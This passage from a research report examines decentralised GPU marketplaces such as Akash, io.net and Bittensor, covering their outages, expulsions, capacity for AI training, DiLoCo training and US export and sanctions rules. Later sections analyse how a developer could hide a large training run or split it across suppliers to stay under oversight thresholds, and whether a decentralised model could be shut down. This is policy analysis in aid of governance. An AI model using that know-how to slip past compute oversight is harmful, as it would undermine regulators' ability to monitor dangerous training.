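Nobody can open or close a lease during a halt, but a short halt should be fairly harmless for a customer whose program is already running. The customer pays by the block, so the escrow should not shrink while there are no new blocks.

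Moving the marketplace to Solana would make Solana's validators responsible for repairing it after a halt. Helius, a company that sells access to Solana, explains that the validators agree on Discord where to restart, rebuild their copies of the ledger from that point, and wait until at least 80% of all stake is back online. The validators restarted the network in February 2023, the day after its performance collapsed. If the network had halted during Hetzner's ban, when 20% to 22% of the stake was missing, the remaining validators might not have had enough stake to restart it.

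The loss of a single validator is much less serious, since Akash has about 100. The blockchain data company Nansen stopped validating Akash in February 2026, along with eight other networks that it considered underperforming. Nansen's *Validator Deprecation* (2026) presents this as a business decision. If many validators left, though, the rest could more easily block a wallet together.

### Covenant AI's quarrel with Bittensor's co-founder

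Covenant AI, a prominent developer on Bittensor, left the network in April 2026 and accused its co-founder, Jacob Steeves, of controlling it behind the scenes. Covenant ran several of Bittensor's subnets, which are separate projects whose contributors earn newly issued tokens. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reported that the price of Bittensor's token, TAO, fell by 15% after the announcement, then partly recovered.

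According to the crypto news site Unchained, Covenant's founder, Sam Dare, alleged that Steeves dominated the "triumvirate" that governs Bittensor, made changes on his own, cut off emissions to Covenant's subnets and sold large amounts of TAO to pressure the team. The next day, Steeves denied forcing Covenant out and said he had no power to suspend emissions, according to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026).

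The ledger's records should show whether Covenant's emissions stopped, and probably whether a change in the rules or a fall in the subnets' popularity was responsible. It would be harder to prove why someone sold tokens. Both men could be partly right, because a large holder can hurt a project by selling, even without special authority over the network.

Covenant's complaint was about income, and neither side alleged that Steeves had switched off a machine. But the effect could be similar on a network where contributors lend computers in return for tokens, because owners have little reason to keep their GPUs working on a project once the tokens stop. A customer who pays providers directly, as on Akash or Golem, doesn't have this weakness.

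### Fake GPUs on io.net

io.net rents out GPUs from many owners and uses Solana as its ledger. In April 2024 it had to remove a huge number of machines that did not exist. The company had promised rewards to people who supplied GPUs, so some of them invented GPUs. The Block's *Solana-based DePIN io.net CEO claims network was attacked in detailed postmortem* quotes the chief executive, Ahmad Shadid, describing a spike of about 1.8 million fake GPUs that tried to connect. His staff spent several days separating them from the real ones and blocking them.

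io.net had already been catching fakes by giving suspicious machines heavy jobs. A real GPU would finish the work, while a fake one had no chip to do it with, so io.net banned it. This is a good test of whether a chip exists, though it costs computing time and may punish an honest owner whose machine crashes.

The clean-up also disrupted the supply of real GPUs. Shadid said that the system was fully working again but that fewer GPUs might be available until partners rejoined. He gave no date for a full recovery.

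Protos' *Solana project CEO says 'sybil attackers' gamed metric hoping for airdrop* reports that io.net's checks reduced a reported total of more than half a million machines to 120,000, and that the total fell to about 12,000 once the company realised that people had cheated the checks as well. A customer who had relied on finding replacements among the roughly 98% of advertised machines that were removed from the total would have been badly misled.

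io.net acted against suppliers rather than customers, and it had an excellent reason. Still, the episode shows that its staff could exclude machines from the entire marketplace without asking the owners of the others. Customers should want somebody to have that power, because paying for imaginary GPUs is worse than having fewer to choose from. They should also want a way for the owner of a real machine to appeal.

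### When Amazon fails

Outages can cut customers off without anyone deciding to. On 20 October 2025, a failure at Amazon's cloud took down the crypto exchange Coinbase, along with Snapchat, Hulu and the online broker Robinhood (Weiss, 2025, *Coinbase, Robinhood down as Amazon outage briefly cripples the internet*). Trading on Coinbase stopped worldwide for three hours. After another outage in 2026, The Pragmatic Engineer's *Reliability fail* (2026) criticised the exchange for learning too little from the first.

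Many people buy tokens through exchanges run by ordinary companies such as Coinbase, so a problem at an exchange can leave customers with no convenient way to pay even while the marketplace is working. In March 2026 Coinbase's service for institutions delayed transfers of Akash's token, AKT, for about two hours, according to IsDown's *Delayed Sends/Receives* (2026). Customers could still buy and sell AKT there, but might have had to wait to move it to a wallet and spend it on computing.

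Keeping a little spare money in escrow solves most of this. The eight-GPU server in the earlier example costs $14.40 an hour, so an extra $43.20 would have kept it running through Coinbase's three-hour outage. A customer who tops up the escrow at the last minute could lose the lease during such an outage.

Dispersed may be more exposed, because if its job-assignment system runs on Amazon's cloud, an Amazon failure could prevent new jobs from starting on healthy machines in people's homes. Google's suspension of Railway similarly made Railway's own computers unreachable.

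### Would anyone notice an expulsion?

Hetzner cut off validators, the Opentensor Foundation stopped every Bittensor user at once, and io.net removed suppliers. None of these cases involved Akash, Golem or Render expelling an AI customer. Such an expulsion could leave little public trace, so a lack of reports would be weak evidence that these marketplaces never expel anyone.

Akash's ledger shows whether the customer or the provider closed a lease, but the reason codes are little help in spotting an expulsion. An expulsion from the Console would be even harder to spot, because the operator would close the leases with the customer's managed wallet, and on the ledger it would look as if the customer had chosen to leave.

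Refusals on Golem leave no public record, and the customer may know only that no provider accepted the job. On Dispersed, the foundation's email about a cancelled job is private, and the customer may not want to reveal that they were accused of writing malware or breaking sanctions. Someone with a small project may rent a GPU elsewhere and forget about it.

Publicising a ban could help a marketplace reassure providers and regulators, but it would conflict with advertising that promises computing nobody can censor. A marketplace with few AI customers may also have expelled none because it has had no cause to.

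A researcher could learn more from an experiment than from waiting for complaints. On Akash, they could easily post identical orders from several wallets, some new and some with a long history, and compare the bids. This would measure only discrimination between wallets, because providers do not see the program before bidding. To find out whether providers object to particular kinds of AI work, the researcher would have to lease similar machines, run different lawful programs on them, and count how many leases providers closed early.

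## How much AI work can these marketplaces carry?

Decentralised marketplaces can run and adapt open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, but have far too few suitable chips to train a leading model. Akash had 249 GPUs in June 2026, while Colossus 1, a single cluster belonging to Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, has 200,000. If a cloud company cut off a developer, the developer could probably move a chatbot to Akash but would have to take a very large training run elsewhere.

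### What Akash has

The June count of 61 providers and 119 GPUs in use comes from *Akash Network AKT* (2026), an investment research note that quotes Akash's public data service for 23 June. Akash had been much larger a few months earlier. It averaged 334 GPUs in the first quarter of 2026, according to a report by the research firm Messari, summarised in TokenPost's *Akash Activates Burn-Mint Model to Link Compute Demand With AKT Value*. That was 57.5% fewer than in the previous quarter, which implies an average of about 786 GPUs in late 2025.

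The summary puts GPU use in early 2026 at 33.7%, but customers were using only 84 of the 334 GPUs, or 25%. The higher figure probably came from dividing the busy GPUs by the idle ones, which gives 33.6%, since the summary's figure for ordinary processors fits the same mistake. In *Akash*, the network's review of 2025, Javed reports average GPU use of 60%. That is close to the figures for the GPUs that Akash's community pool subsidised, so it may not describe the whole network.

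The best breakdown by chip also comes from the subsidies. The table combines the second round, which token holders approved in November 2024, with a renewal in early 2026. The figures are from Akash Network's *Provider Incentive Pilot 3*, *PIP3.5* and *GPU Rental Pricing*.

| Chip | GPUs in the second round | GPUs in the 2026 renewal | Average use, December 2024 to November 2025 | Hourly price, 25 November 2026 |
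|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 456 | 24 | 59% | $2.73 |
| H200 | 88 | 64 | 57% | None listed |
| A100 | 160 | 32 | 62% | $1.67 (80 GB version) |
| RTX 4090 | 104 | 0 | 56% | $0.36 |

These funded contracts exclude any GPUs that providers supplied without a subsidy, but they still show how quickly the supply of good chips can change. A 2024 count had found 85 A100s on Akash, the second round paid for 160, and the renewal covered only 32.

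A listed GPU may also be hard to rent. In *Akash Network*, a review for a rating of cloud companies, Nanos, Nishball and Patel describe trying to rent one H200 when Akash had 64 providers. They couldn't get an H200 or an H100, then tried some consumer cards and received no bids for those either. One failed attempt doesn't prove the chips were never available, but a customer who has just lost its machines elsewhere may get only one attempt.

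Ordinary cloud companies were short of chips too. *The Great GPU Shortage* found that even 64 H100s or H200s were hard to rent, and half the suppliers SemiAnalysis asked were sold out. An evicted customer with a large job could therefore have trouble replacing its machines anywhere.

### Who pays for the GPUs

Overclock Labs arranged the subsidised contracts with money from the community pool. When the older contracts were about to expire, it warned token holders that Akash would lose the GPUs without further funding. It dropped a plan to add 32 of Nvidia's newer B200s, which were expensive and hard to find, and used that money to help keep 120 older GPUs for a year.

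The company had also brought in 32 smaller GPUs under an earlier programme. If all 152 were online in June, they made up 61% of Akash's GPUs. The other 97 would average fewer than two for each of the 61 providers. The contracts show that much of the supply depended on one company and one fund, though they don't show which provider owned the most machines. If token holders stopped paying, Akash could lose more than half its GPUs even if no one refused a customer.

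The subsidised GPUs have begun to cover their cost. The contracts for the 120 GPUs cost about $4,570 a day. Akash Network reports that these GPUs earned $2,297 a day in February 2026, about half their cost, and $4,950 a day in May. A provider might therefore be willing to take over some of the contracts without a subsidy if prices and demand held up.

### Are the larger networks big enough?

Some networks advertise far more machines than Akash. Salad, which token holders have voted to bring into Render, has reported 60,000 active machines a day. Render's own marketplace, Dispersed, publishes rules on which GPUs qualify, but those rules don't show how many have joined.

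io.net claimed more than 300,000 verified GPUs in early 2026, according to TXID, which added that the amount of use was unclear. The claim needs better evidence, because io.net's reported total had once fallen from more than half a million machines to about 12,000 after it removed fakes. TXID isn't a very reliable guide to these networks either. It gives Akash about 18,000 active leases at a time, while Messari's average was 583.

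Pearl, a blockchain that pays GPU owners in its own token, shows that a network can attract an enormous amount of hardware without doing any AI work. Its backers said that the same calculations would secure the ledger and run AI models. *The Usefulness Gap in Proof-of-Useful-Work* (Basu, 2026) found that the most popular mining software appeared to multiply random numbers instead, which Pearl's rules allow.

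Basu estimated that Pearl had the equivalent of 320,000 GPUs. The estimate divides the network's total speed by roughly that of a modest gaming card, so it isn't a count of machines. Of the 8,012 machines Basu sorted by speed, only 289 were at least as fast as an H100.

Pearl mining took GPUs away from other customers. On vast.ai, a rental marketplace with about 2,000 cheaper machines, use rose from 57% to 94% after the mining software came out in May 2026, and prices rose by 38%. Prices for data-centre GPUs, which fewer people used for mining, rose by only 15%, so Basu attributes the remaining 23 percentage points to Pearl. An AI customer can lose access to cheap GPUs in a couple of weeks if the owners find a use that pays better.

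### Reserving GPUs with Akash Forwards

Akash plans to let customers buy GPU time months in advance. Overclock Labs' *Akash Unveils Akash Forwards, Bringing Commodity-Style Forward Trading to AI Compute* (2026) announced the market on 17 November. Bacudo's *Akash launches forward market for future GPU capacity* (2026) says that a pilot for "certified participants" will start in the first quarter of 2027 and that the public should be able to join in the second.

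Each contract will fix the price, the grade of GPU, the region and the month of delivery. The contracts will cover servers with eight of Nvidia's B300s, as well as H200s and RTX Pro 6000s. Daily auctions will set the prices, and an automated clearing system will stand between buyers and sellers and settle accounts daily in dollars. Akash will match each buyer with a verified provider shortly before the delivery month. A buyer whose plans change can sell the contract before then.

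A contract of this kind could protect a small developer against a sudden price rise. It could also help a provider pay for new machines, because the provider can sell computing time before the month begins. But whoever certifies participants could refuse a customer, and the clearing system could become another means of controlling access.

During the delivery month, Akash's validators will check every lease once an hour. This would help because ordinary leases can stay open and keep charging after a provider switches off the machine. If a provider fails, the system will look for a replacement among the GPUs available to rent immediately. That may work for common chips, but in late November 2026 Akash showed no current price for a B300 and told customers to request access. A customer who had reserved eight B300s could be left with a broken contract and no replacement.

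### How long would a large training run take?

An H100 can do about 4×10^14 useful FLOP a second when training a model, which is roughly 40% of its advertised top speed. A thousand of them can do 4×10^17. At that rate, a training run of 10^25 FLOP would take 289 days, and one of 10^26 would take almost eight years.

The table compares this with Akash and Colossus 1, using State of AI's *Compute Index* for the size of Colossus 1. It counts each H200 as one H100, since the two do arithmetic at about the same speed.

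| Chips | Time for 10^25 FLOP | Time for 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| The 88 H100s and H200s in Akash's 2026 renewal | 9 years | 90 years |
| All 249 GPUs on Akash in June 2026, if every one were an H100 | 3.2 years | 32 years |
| 1,000 H100s | 289 days | 7.9 years |
| Colossus 1, with 200,000 H100s and H200s | 35 hours | 14 days |

The calculation assumes that no chip ever fails or waits for another, and that adding chips always speeds up the work in proportion. Even a good data centre falls short of this, and machines scattered across the internet would do worse. Heim and colleagues estimate that a run of 10^26 FLOP would take 60,000 H100s 90 days. That implies about half the speed per chip assumed here, so the real times could be nearly twice as long.

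Money is also a constraint. A run of 10^25 FLOP would need about 6.9 million H100-hours, which would cost $19 million at Akash's November 2026 price. That is six times what customers spent on Akash in all of 2025, which was $3.15 million according to Javed. An order that big would also push the price up.

### Why it is hard to combine separate machines

Developers often speed up training by giving each group of GPUs a complete copy of the model and a different share of the data. Each group calculates how its data should change the weights. The groups then average their changes to keep the copies identical and move on to the next batch.

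The averaging is quick over the fast connections inside a data centre, but much slower over the internet. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) gives the example of a batch that takes 4 seconds to process. If exchanging the data takes 1 second, the GPUs are working 80% of the time. If it takes 60 seconds over the internet, they are working only 6.25% of the time.

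Akash has been trying to improve the connections between its machines. Overclock Labs' engineering plan for the second quarter of 2026 included support for InfiniBand, a very fast network for linking servers. Akash Network says InfiniBand "unlocks large-scale distributed AI training". Akash now offers it on reserved clusters, but it only links servers in the same data centre, so it can't join GPUs in two providers' buildings.

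### How DiLoCo reduces the waiting

DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication) is a training method that lets each site work alone for much longer. All the sites start with the same model. Each one trains its own copy on its own data for up to 500 batches, then calculates how much its weights have changed. The sites exchange and average these changes, and a separate step uses the average to update the shared model. The sites then start again from the updated model.

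In Kryś and colleagues' example, 500 batches take about 33 minutes and the exchange still takes one minute, so the GPUs now work 97% of the time. The risk is that the copies could drift apart between exchanges and no longer average into a good model. Kryś and colleagues report that results in early experiments were as good as those of ordinary training or better, and that the method seemed to work better as models grew. DiLoCo also works well when a site drops out or when sites have different kinds of data.

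If ten equal sites share a training run and one provider evicts the customer, the other nine can continue. The customer loses a tenth of its speed and perhaps half an hour of one site's work. With ordinary training in a single building, an eviction stops everything until the customer finds a new cluster and reloads the last saved copy of the model.

With DiLoCo, every site still needs enough memory to train the whole model. Common training methods use about 16 bytes per parameter, so a 10-billion-parameter model needs around 160 GB at each site. A 24 GB gaming card could hold a model of only 1.5 billion parameters. Developers can reduce the memory needed, though this usually slows training. For now, the method is better suited to linking small data centres than home computers.

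A home internet connection is another bottleneck. Even if each parameter takes only one byte to send, the changes to a 10-billion-parameter model come to 10 GB. A connection that uploads 100 megabits a second would need more than 13 minutes to send them.

### What decentralised training has produced

Large companies already train AI models across several data centres. Kryś and colleagues call this "distributed training" if one organisation coordinates it, and give GPT-4.5 and Gemini 1.5 as examples. They use "decentralised training" only for runs in which many parties contribute machines and no central body is in charge. No project had fully achieved this when they wrote in 2025, because somebody still coordinated the machines or ran a server that the others depended on.

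The startup Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, on GPUs on different continents. The machines used ordinary internet connections and synchronised only once every 38 minutes. Kryś and colleagues say that the decentralised models of this period scored below others of similar size, though their makers mainly wanted to show that the method worked. Researchers later found that INTELLECT-2, which received additional decentralised training to improve its reasoning, seemed to do worse than the model it started from. The decentralised method may not be the cause, since the same kind of training can go wrong in a data centre.

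Covenant AI, the developer that left Bittensor in April 2026, has trained a much larger model, Covenant-72B, which has 72 billion parameters and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens. These tokens are pieces of text, often words or parts of words, and are unrelated to the tokens people trade. Covenant AI let anyone with suitable machines take part in the training, and reported scores competitive with those of centrally trained models that had used as much computing or more.

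By a common rule of thumb, training takes 6 FLOP per parameter for each token of text. That puts Covenant-72B at about 4.8×10^23 FLOP and INTELLECT-1, which was trained on about a trillion tokens, at 6×10^22. Covenant's run was about eight times larger than INTELLECT-1's, but a run of 10^25 FLOP would be about 21 times larger than Covenant's.

In theory, the 88 H100s and H200s in Akash's 2026 renewal would need 20 days to do as much arithmetic as the INTELLECT-1 run, and about five months to match Covenant's. A customer would have to rent all of them and keep them busy, which seems unlikely when other customers are already using more than half. But runs of this size are no longer far beyond the market's capacity, though runs of 10^25 operations still are.

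Decentralised projects might also get machines from volunteers, outside the rental markets. The largest volunteer effort so far is Folding@home, which simulates proteins on people's home computers and had about 280,000 GPUs at its peak. Kryś and colleagues warn against counting those GPUs as AI capacity, because protein simulations split into pieces far more easily than AI training does. Volunteers may also be less willing to pay for the electricity if a company would benefit.

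### Adapting and running open models

Fine-tuning, or training an existing model a little further for a particular purpose, needs much less computing. Fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens of text takes about 4.8×10^18 FLOP, according to the same rule of thumb. One H100 could do that in about three hours and 20 minutes, for around $9 at Akash's price. A 70-billion-parameter model would need several GPUs to fit in memory, but eight H100s could do the same job in under four hours for about $80.

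Many developers now improve a model's reasoning by having it attempt many problems and rewarding the good answers. This method suits scattered machines well because most of the work is generating attempts, and the machines that do it only have to send back text and scores. Kryś and colleagues note that a single Apple desktop computer with 512 GB of memory can run DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion parameters. A home computer could therefore help improve such a model, even though it could never train one.

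Inference is the easiest AI work for these marketplaces to take on. *Akash Network* (Javed, 2026) reports that AkashML, which sells access to open models running on Akash, was handling 1.7 billion tokens a day through the website OpenRouter in early 2026, or about 20,000 a second. If each GPU handled 400 tokens a second, about 50 GPUs would be enough. The true number could well be higher, because some of the large models AkashML offers need several GPUs each, but it could still be far smaller than a training cluster.

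### Paying strangers to run a model

In *A Compute Center Anyone Can Join*, Lin and Zhang (2026) propose a market for inference on people's own GPUs. They don't expect it to compete with big data centres straight away. It would start with jobs, such as translating documents or labelling data, that fit on one consumer GPU, can wait a few seconds and involve no private data. The last condition matters because the owner of an ordinary machine can read whatever a customer sends.

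The difficulty is that an owner could cheat by running a smaller, cheaper model than the one the customer paid for, and checking an answer takes about as much computing as producing it. Lin and Zhang therefore propose checking only a few answers, chosen at random after the owner has delivered them, and holding back each owner's earnings for a week. An owner caught cheating would lose all the money still held.

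Cheating doesn't pay if:

chance of a check × chance that the check catches the cheat × money at risk ≥ gain from cheating

Suppose an owner does 2,000 jobs a day at one cent each. After a week, the system is holding $140. The most the owner can gain by cheating on one job is about a cent, and a check catches a cheat 90% of the time. Checking one job in 12,600 is enough to make cheating unprofitable. Lin and Zhang double the rate for safety, to about one check every three days. An owner who does ten times as many jobs has ten times as much money at risk, and so needs no more checks per day.

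False accusations are a bigger problem, because each one costs an honest owner a week's earnings. Lin and Zhang calculate that if owners will accept losing 1% of their income this way, a check can wrongly flag at most 0.9% of the honest jobs it examines. That limit may be hard to meet on a network of home computers, since different GPUs can give slightly different answers even when everyone is honest.

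Owners also need a steady supply of work. At the prices Lin and Zhang use, an owner earns 5.6 cents per million tokens. If a 350-watt card handles one request at a time, the electricity to produce them costs 7.8 cents, so the owner loses money. The electricity cost falls to 1.9 cents if the card handles enough requests at once to reach 400 tokens a second.

BeeNet, an early service of this kind, is already running. Lin and Zhang sent it 32 requests on 18 October 2026, and all succeeded. But every answer carried the same label, for a cluster of RTX 4090s, so the test showed little about how the system would work with independent owners.

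The proposal initially gives a lot of power to the gateway, the service that receives each job and chooses a machine. It could refuse a customer even if thousands of machine owners were willing to help. Lin and Zhang want several operators to share the same rules eventually, so that a refused customer could try another gateway. Until then, customers of such a network would be in much the same position as customers of Dispersed.

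### Could a large training run stay hidden?

Kryś and colleagues argue that low-communication training could weaken compute governance, because it removes the need to put all the chips in one place. Several small data centres, or a network of volunteers, would be much harder to notice than one large data centre.

The numbers support part of this argument. Even with perfect coordination, a developer would need about 790 H100s to complete a run of 10^25 FLOP in a year. The chips alone would use about 550 kilowatts at full power. Divided among ten sites, that is only 55 kilowatts each, which would hardly stand out in an ordinary data centre.

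A secretive developer would do better to buy those chips or rent them privately, because renting them on a marketplace would attract more attention. The developer would need nine times as many H100s and H200s as Akash's 2026 renewal covered. Anyone watching Akash's ledger could see a sudden demand for hundreds of H100s, though not who was behind it.

Kryś and colleagues warn that low-communication training also makes it easier to split a run among several suppliers so that each part stays below a size that triggers government oversight, a practice called compute structuring. Before DiLoCo, the constant exchange of data made such splitting slow and easier to spot. They think suppliers could still detect it from how much data their customers exchange and with whom, but only if the suppliers share information, and a careful developer might disguise the pattern. They are unsure how likely anyone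 is to try.

The shortage of chips currently makes it harder to split a run across suppliers. Ten suppliers would each have to provide 79 H100s for a year, and SemiAnalysis found that even 64 were hard to get. A split run is more likely to use ordinary cloud companies than decentralised marketplaces, because the cloud companies have far more suitable chips. That could change if chips became plentiful, or if better algorithms let developers build a dangerous model with much less computing.

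### Could anyone still shut a model down?

Kryś and colleagues also worry that no one could shut down a truly decentralised network. If machines could join without permission and find one another without a central server, an authority that closed one site would only slow the others down. Existing projects are not that decentralised. An authority could still approach the people who coordinate a training run or, on Akash, Overclock Labs, which manages a large share of the suitable GPUs.

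An inference service with millions of users would be vulnerable for a different reason. It needs many GPUs to answer everyone promptly, so losing a few large suppliers would make it slow or force it to turn users away. Kryś and colleagues similarly argue that publishing a model's weights makes the model available to everyone, but few people can afford to run it on a large scale.

A small model is much harder to stop. If it fits on one gaming graphics card, its user can move it to another provider in minutes or run it at home. Closing every decentralised marketplace would make little difference to someone who already owns a suitable computer and has downloaded the weights.

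## What do export controls, sanctions and identity rules ask of a marketplace?

No American or European law in force in December 2026 requires a compute marketplace to check the identity of every customer. But American companies and individuals can break US sanctions by serving a customer the sanctions cover, even by mistake. Since November, the United States has also required large overseas data centres to find out who owns the companies that rent from them. These rules work best when the owner of the machines knows the customers. On Akash and Golem, the owner usually doesn't know them, and sometimes nobody does.

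### Renting a chip is not exporting it

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls at the US Commerce Department, has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on 31 May, confirmed that exporters need a licence to ship these chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, wherever the company's office is. BIS calls the embargoed countries group D:5, which includes China, Russia and Iran. "Restricted countries" below means D:5 and Macau.

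For many years the rules on renting were much looser. BIS advised in January 2009 that selling computing capacity over a network was not an export, and repeated that advice in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that couldn't buy an H100 could therefore usually rent one lawfully in Malaysia. Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) attributes the growth of several overseas GPU rental businesses to this gap.

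BIS narrowed the gap slightly on 13 May 2025 with a policy statement for cloud companies and their suppliers. Exporters may need a licence to sell chips to a cloud company if they know that the company will use them to train a model for a customer from a restricted country, and that the model will serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. Americans who help with such training in other ways may also need one. An Akash provider would rarely know this, because it sees the program only after the lease exists, and code for training a military model can look much like any other training code.

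BIS has also attached identity checks to some export licences. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a January rule on sending H200-class chips to China, requires applicants to show that customer checks will prevent unauthorised remote use, and to list remote users in certain countries. The owner of such chips couldn't safely offer them to anyone with a crypto wallet, but could still use an Akash allowlist to serve a few customers it had already identified.

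### The November 2026 rule

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November, goes considerably further. BIS says it is meant to stop people from using data centres in third countries to get around the limits on shipping chips.

The rule still formally controls the chip rather than the rental. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers an advanced chip needs a licence if they know it will go into a data centre that supplies "significant" computing to companies from restricted countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that "significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP).

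A chip's TPP is roughly its top speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 can do about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800. The threshold equals roughly 760 H100s. The table compares the threshold with the machines discussed earlier, counting an H200 as equal to an H100.

| Chips | Total TPP | Share of the threshold |
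|---|---|---|
| One server with eight H100s | 127,000 | 1% |
| The 88 H100s and H200s in Akash's 2026 renewal | 1.4 million | 12% |
| All 249 GPUs on Akash in June 2026, if every one were an H100 | 3.9 million | 33% |
| 1,000 H100s | 15.8 million | 132% |
| Colossus 1, with 200,000 H100s and H200s | 3.2 billion | 264 times |

On those figures, the rule wouldn't apply to Akash even if Chinese companies rented every GPU on it. But the threshold is fairly low by the standards of AI training. A customer with 760 H100s would need just over a year to complete a training run of 10^25 FLOP.

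US export regulations count a change of use or user within a foreign country as a transfer, so a chip can come under the control without being moved. Morrison Foerster notes that the control applies if a data centre starts supplying restricted companies after buying its chips, even if the current owner had no part in the original sale.

Rogelberg (2026) reported in *U.S. lawmakers crack down on smuggled chips* that the rule does not cover data centres inside the United States. It therefore does not apply to American machines on Dispersed.

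The threshold applies to a single data centre or to several "linked" ones, which share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole. Independent Akash providers probably don't meet that description, because they compete for jobs and don't normally copy data to one another. Dispersed comes closer, because one system assigns jobs to all its machines. However, it's far from clear that a gaming computer in somebody's house is a data centre.

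Distributed training makes the definition harder to apply. A customer could rent from ten unconnected data centres and train one model across them with DiLoCo, using software to link the machines, perhaps without the owners' knowledge. BIS might argue that the training run links the sites, while the owners could reply that they share nothing with one another. The outcome would matter a great deal to a small supplier, because ten owners with 79 H100s each would together exceed the threshold, though each would supply only about a tenth of it.

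### What a data centre has to find out

BIS requires data centres and chip exporters to investigate their customers thoroughly, including whether anyone from a restricted country owns or controls a customer, even through other companies. This is the closest thing to a general identity rule for large data centres outside the United States. An owner with eight GPUs could supply only 1% of the threshold, so it has little reason to investigate its customers under this rule unless BIS treats it as part of a larger linked group.

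An owner breaks the rule only if it has "knowledge", which under US export regulations includes awareness that something is highly probable. An owner can't protect itself by deliberately avoiding the facts, because BIS can infer knowledge from that avoidance. A German data centre that received an anonymous order for 1,000 H100s and asked no questions would be taking a considerable risk. An owner that received an order for one GPU could much more plausibly say that it suspected nothing.

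Dispersed has more customer information than Akash or Golem, but perhaps not what it needs to apply the November rule. It asks for the customer's nationality and home address, while the rule depends on a company's headquarters and ultimate parent. An employee with a French passport and a Paris address could be renting for a company that a Chinese group owns. Golem's certificates are weaker still, since they require only a display name and an email address.

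The rule also exempts commercial recommendation systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers. To rely on this exemption, an owner would have to know what the customer's program does as well as who the customer is. A cloud company can write permitted uses into a contract and ask for evidence, but an Akash provider has no such contract with a customer it knows only by a wallet address, unless it arranges one separately.

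*US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes a second part of the rule that could affect the supply of machines. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because BIS considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal. American companies are exempt if they file monthly reports. An independent owner in Brazil who wants H100s to rent out on a marketplace therefore depends on the exporter getting a licence, while an American cloud company's Brazilian branch can get them without one if the company files the reports.

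Parts of BIS's interim final rule could change, because it is already binding but open to public comment until 19 January 2027. Data centres already supplying restricted companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February, to get a licence. Morrison Foerster considers some of BIS's claims about the legality of earlier rentals "contestable", so the old law may also be less settled than the 2009 opinion suggested.

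### Bills and an unfinished identity rule

The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS direct authority over remote use. The House of Representatives passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026), but the Senate had still not voted on it at the end of July. BIS says that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the November rule and directed the bureau's work on it. They still built the rule around the movement of chips, which suggests that they were working without the authority the Act would give.

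The bill would let BIS choose which countries and machines to cover. According to Freshfields, the remote access test would require only negligence about whether someone was using the item remotely. That would be easy to establish against any marketplace, since marketplaces sell remote use.

It is less certain that the bill would cover a marketplace. IAPS's policy brief *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* argues that the Senate version defines cloud infrastructure too narrowly and recommends broadening the definition. A definition written for ordinary cloud companies could leave out an operator that neither owns nor manages the machines. If Congress broadened the definition carelessly, it could cover someone who publishes marketplace software and has no customers.

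A more modest bill, the Cloud Security Act, would let cloud companies report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries to the Commerce Department. IANS' *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026) reported its introduction in June. An Akash provider could report little more than a wallet address and perhaps an internet address.

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed the rule that would have changed these marketplaces most. It would have required American cloud companies and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of foreign customers, keep records, and report those who trained large models with potential for cyberattacks. The department appears never to have finalised it. The 2023 executive order behind the AI reporting duty is no longer in force, though the identity checks also rested on an earlier order.

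The draft covered any American who offered computing that customers could use to run their own software. Read literally, that includes a student in Ohio renting out a graphics card on Golem. Large cloud companies could spread the cost of checking customers' identities over their sales, but the student would probably stop renting out the card. A workable version would need either an exemption for small owners or a shared identity service, which would become a new point where access could be blocked.

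### Sanctions apply even to honest mistakes

US Treasury sanctions bind American citizens and residents, American companies, and anyone in the United States. With some exceptions, they may not serve people on the Treasury's list, companies at least half owned by people on it, or customers in places under a broad embargo, such as Iran, Cuba and North Korea. China isn't under a broad embargo, but some Chinese companies are on the list.

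The Treasury can impose a civil penalty on someone who didn't know they were dealing with a sanctioned customer, though it tends to be more lenient with companies that tried to comply. This liability is much harsher on a marketplace than the November export rule, because an American provider may have no practical way to identify the person behind a wallet.

Two settlements show what the Treasury expects of online services. In December 2020 the wallet company BitGo agreed to pay $98,830 for serving customers in places including Iran and Crimea. BitGo had recorded their IP addresses for security but had not used them to screen for sanctions. In 2021 SAP, the German software company that later blocked Nayara's technical support, settled with American authorities over sales to Iran. Its cloud businesses had let about 2,360 people in Iran use services based in the United States.

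The Akash Console's operator is in a similar position to BitGo, because it runs accounts and can see where customers connect from. Someone who uses Akash with their own wallet sends instructions directly to the provider, so the provider may also see their IP address. An IP address is imperfect evidence of location, but an American provider who logged connections from Tehran and ignored them would risk penalties. The Treasury also lists some sanctioned wallet addresses, which a provider could block. But a sanctioned customer can open a new wallet at any time, so a wallet's absence from the list is weak evidence that its owner isn't sanctioned.

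Overclock Labs' Homenode terms, which bind only machine owners, still exclude residents of Syria, although the United States ended its broad sanctions on the country in mid-2025. Dispersed's foundation is in the Cayman Islands, but American machine owners on Dispersed are themselves responsible for obeying US sanctions.

EU sanctions are less strict, generally excusing people who neither knew nor had reasonable cause to suspect that they were breaking the rules. A package adopted in October 2025 also restricted sales of AI and high-performance computing services to Russia, so renting out GPUs can now breach EU sanctions even when no chip crosses a border.

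### Money gets checked more often than machines

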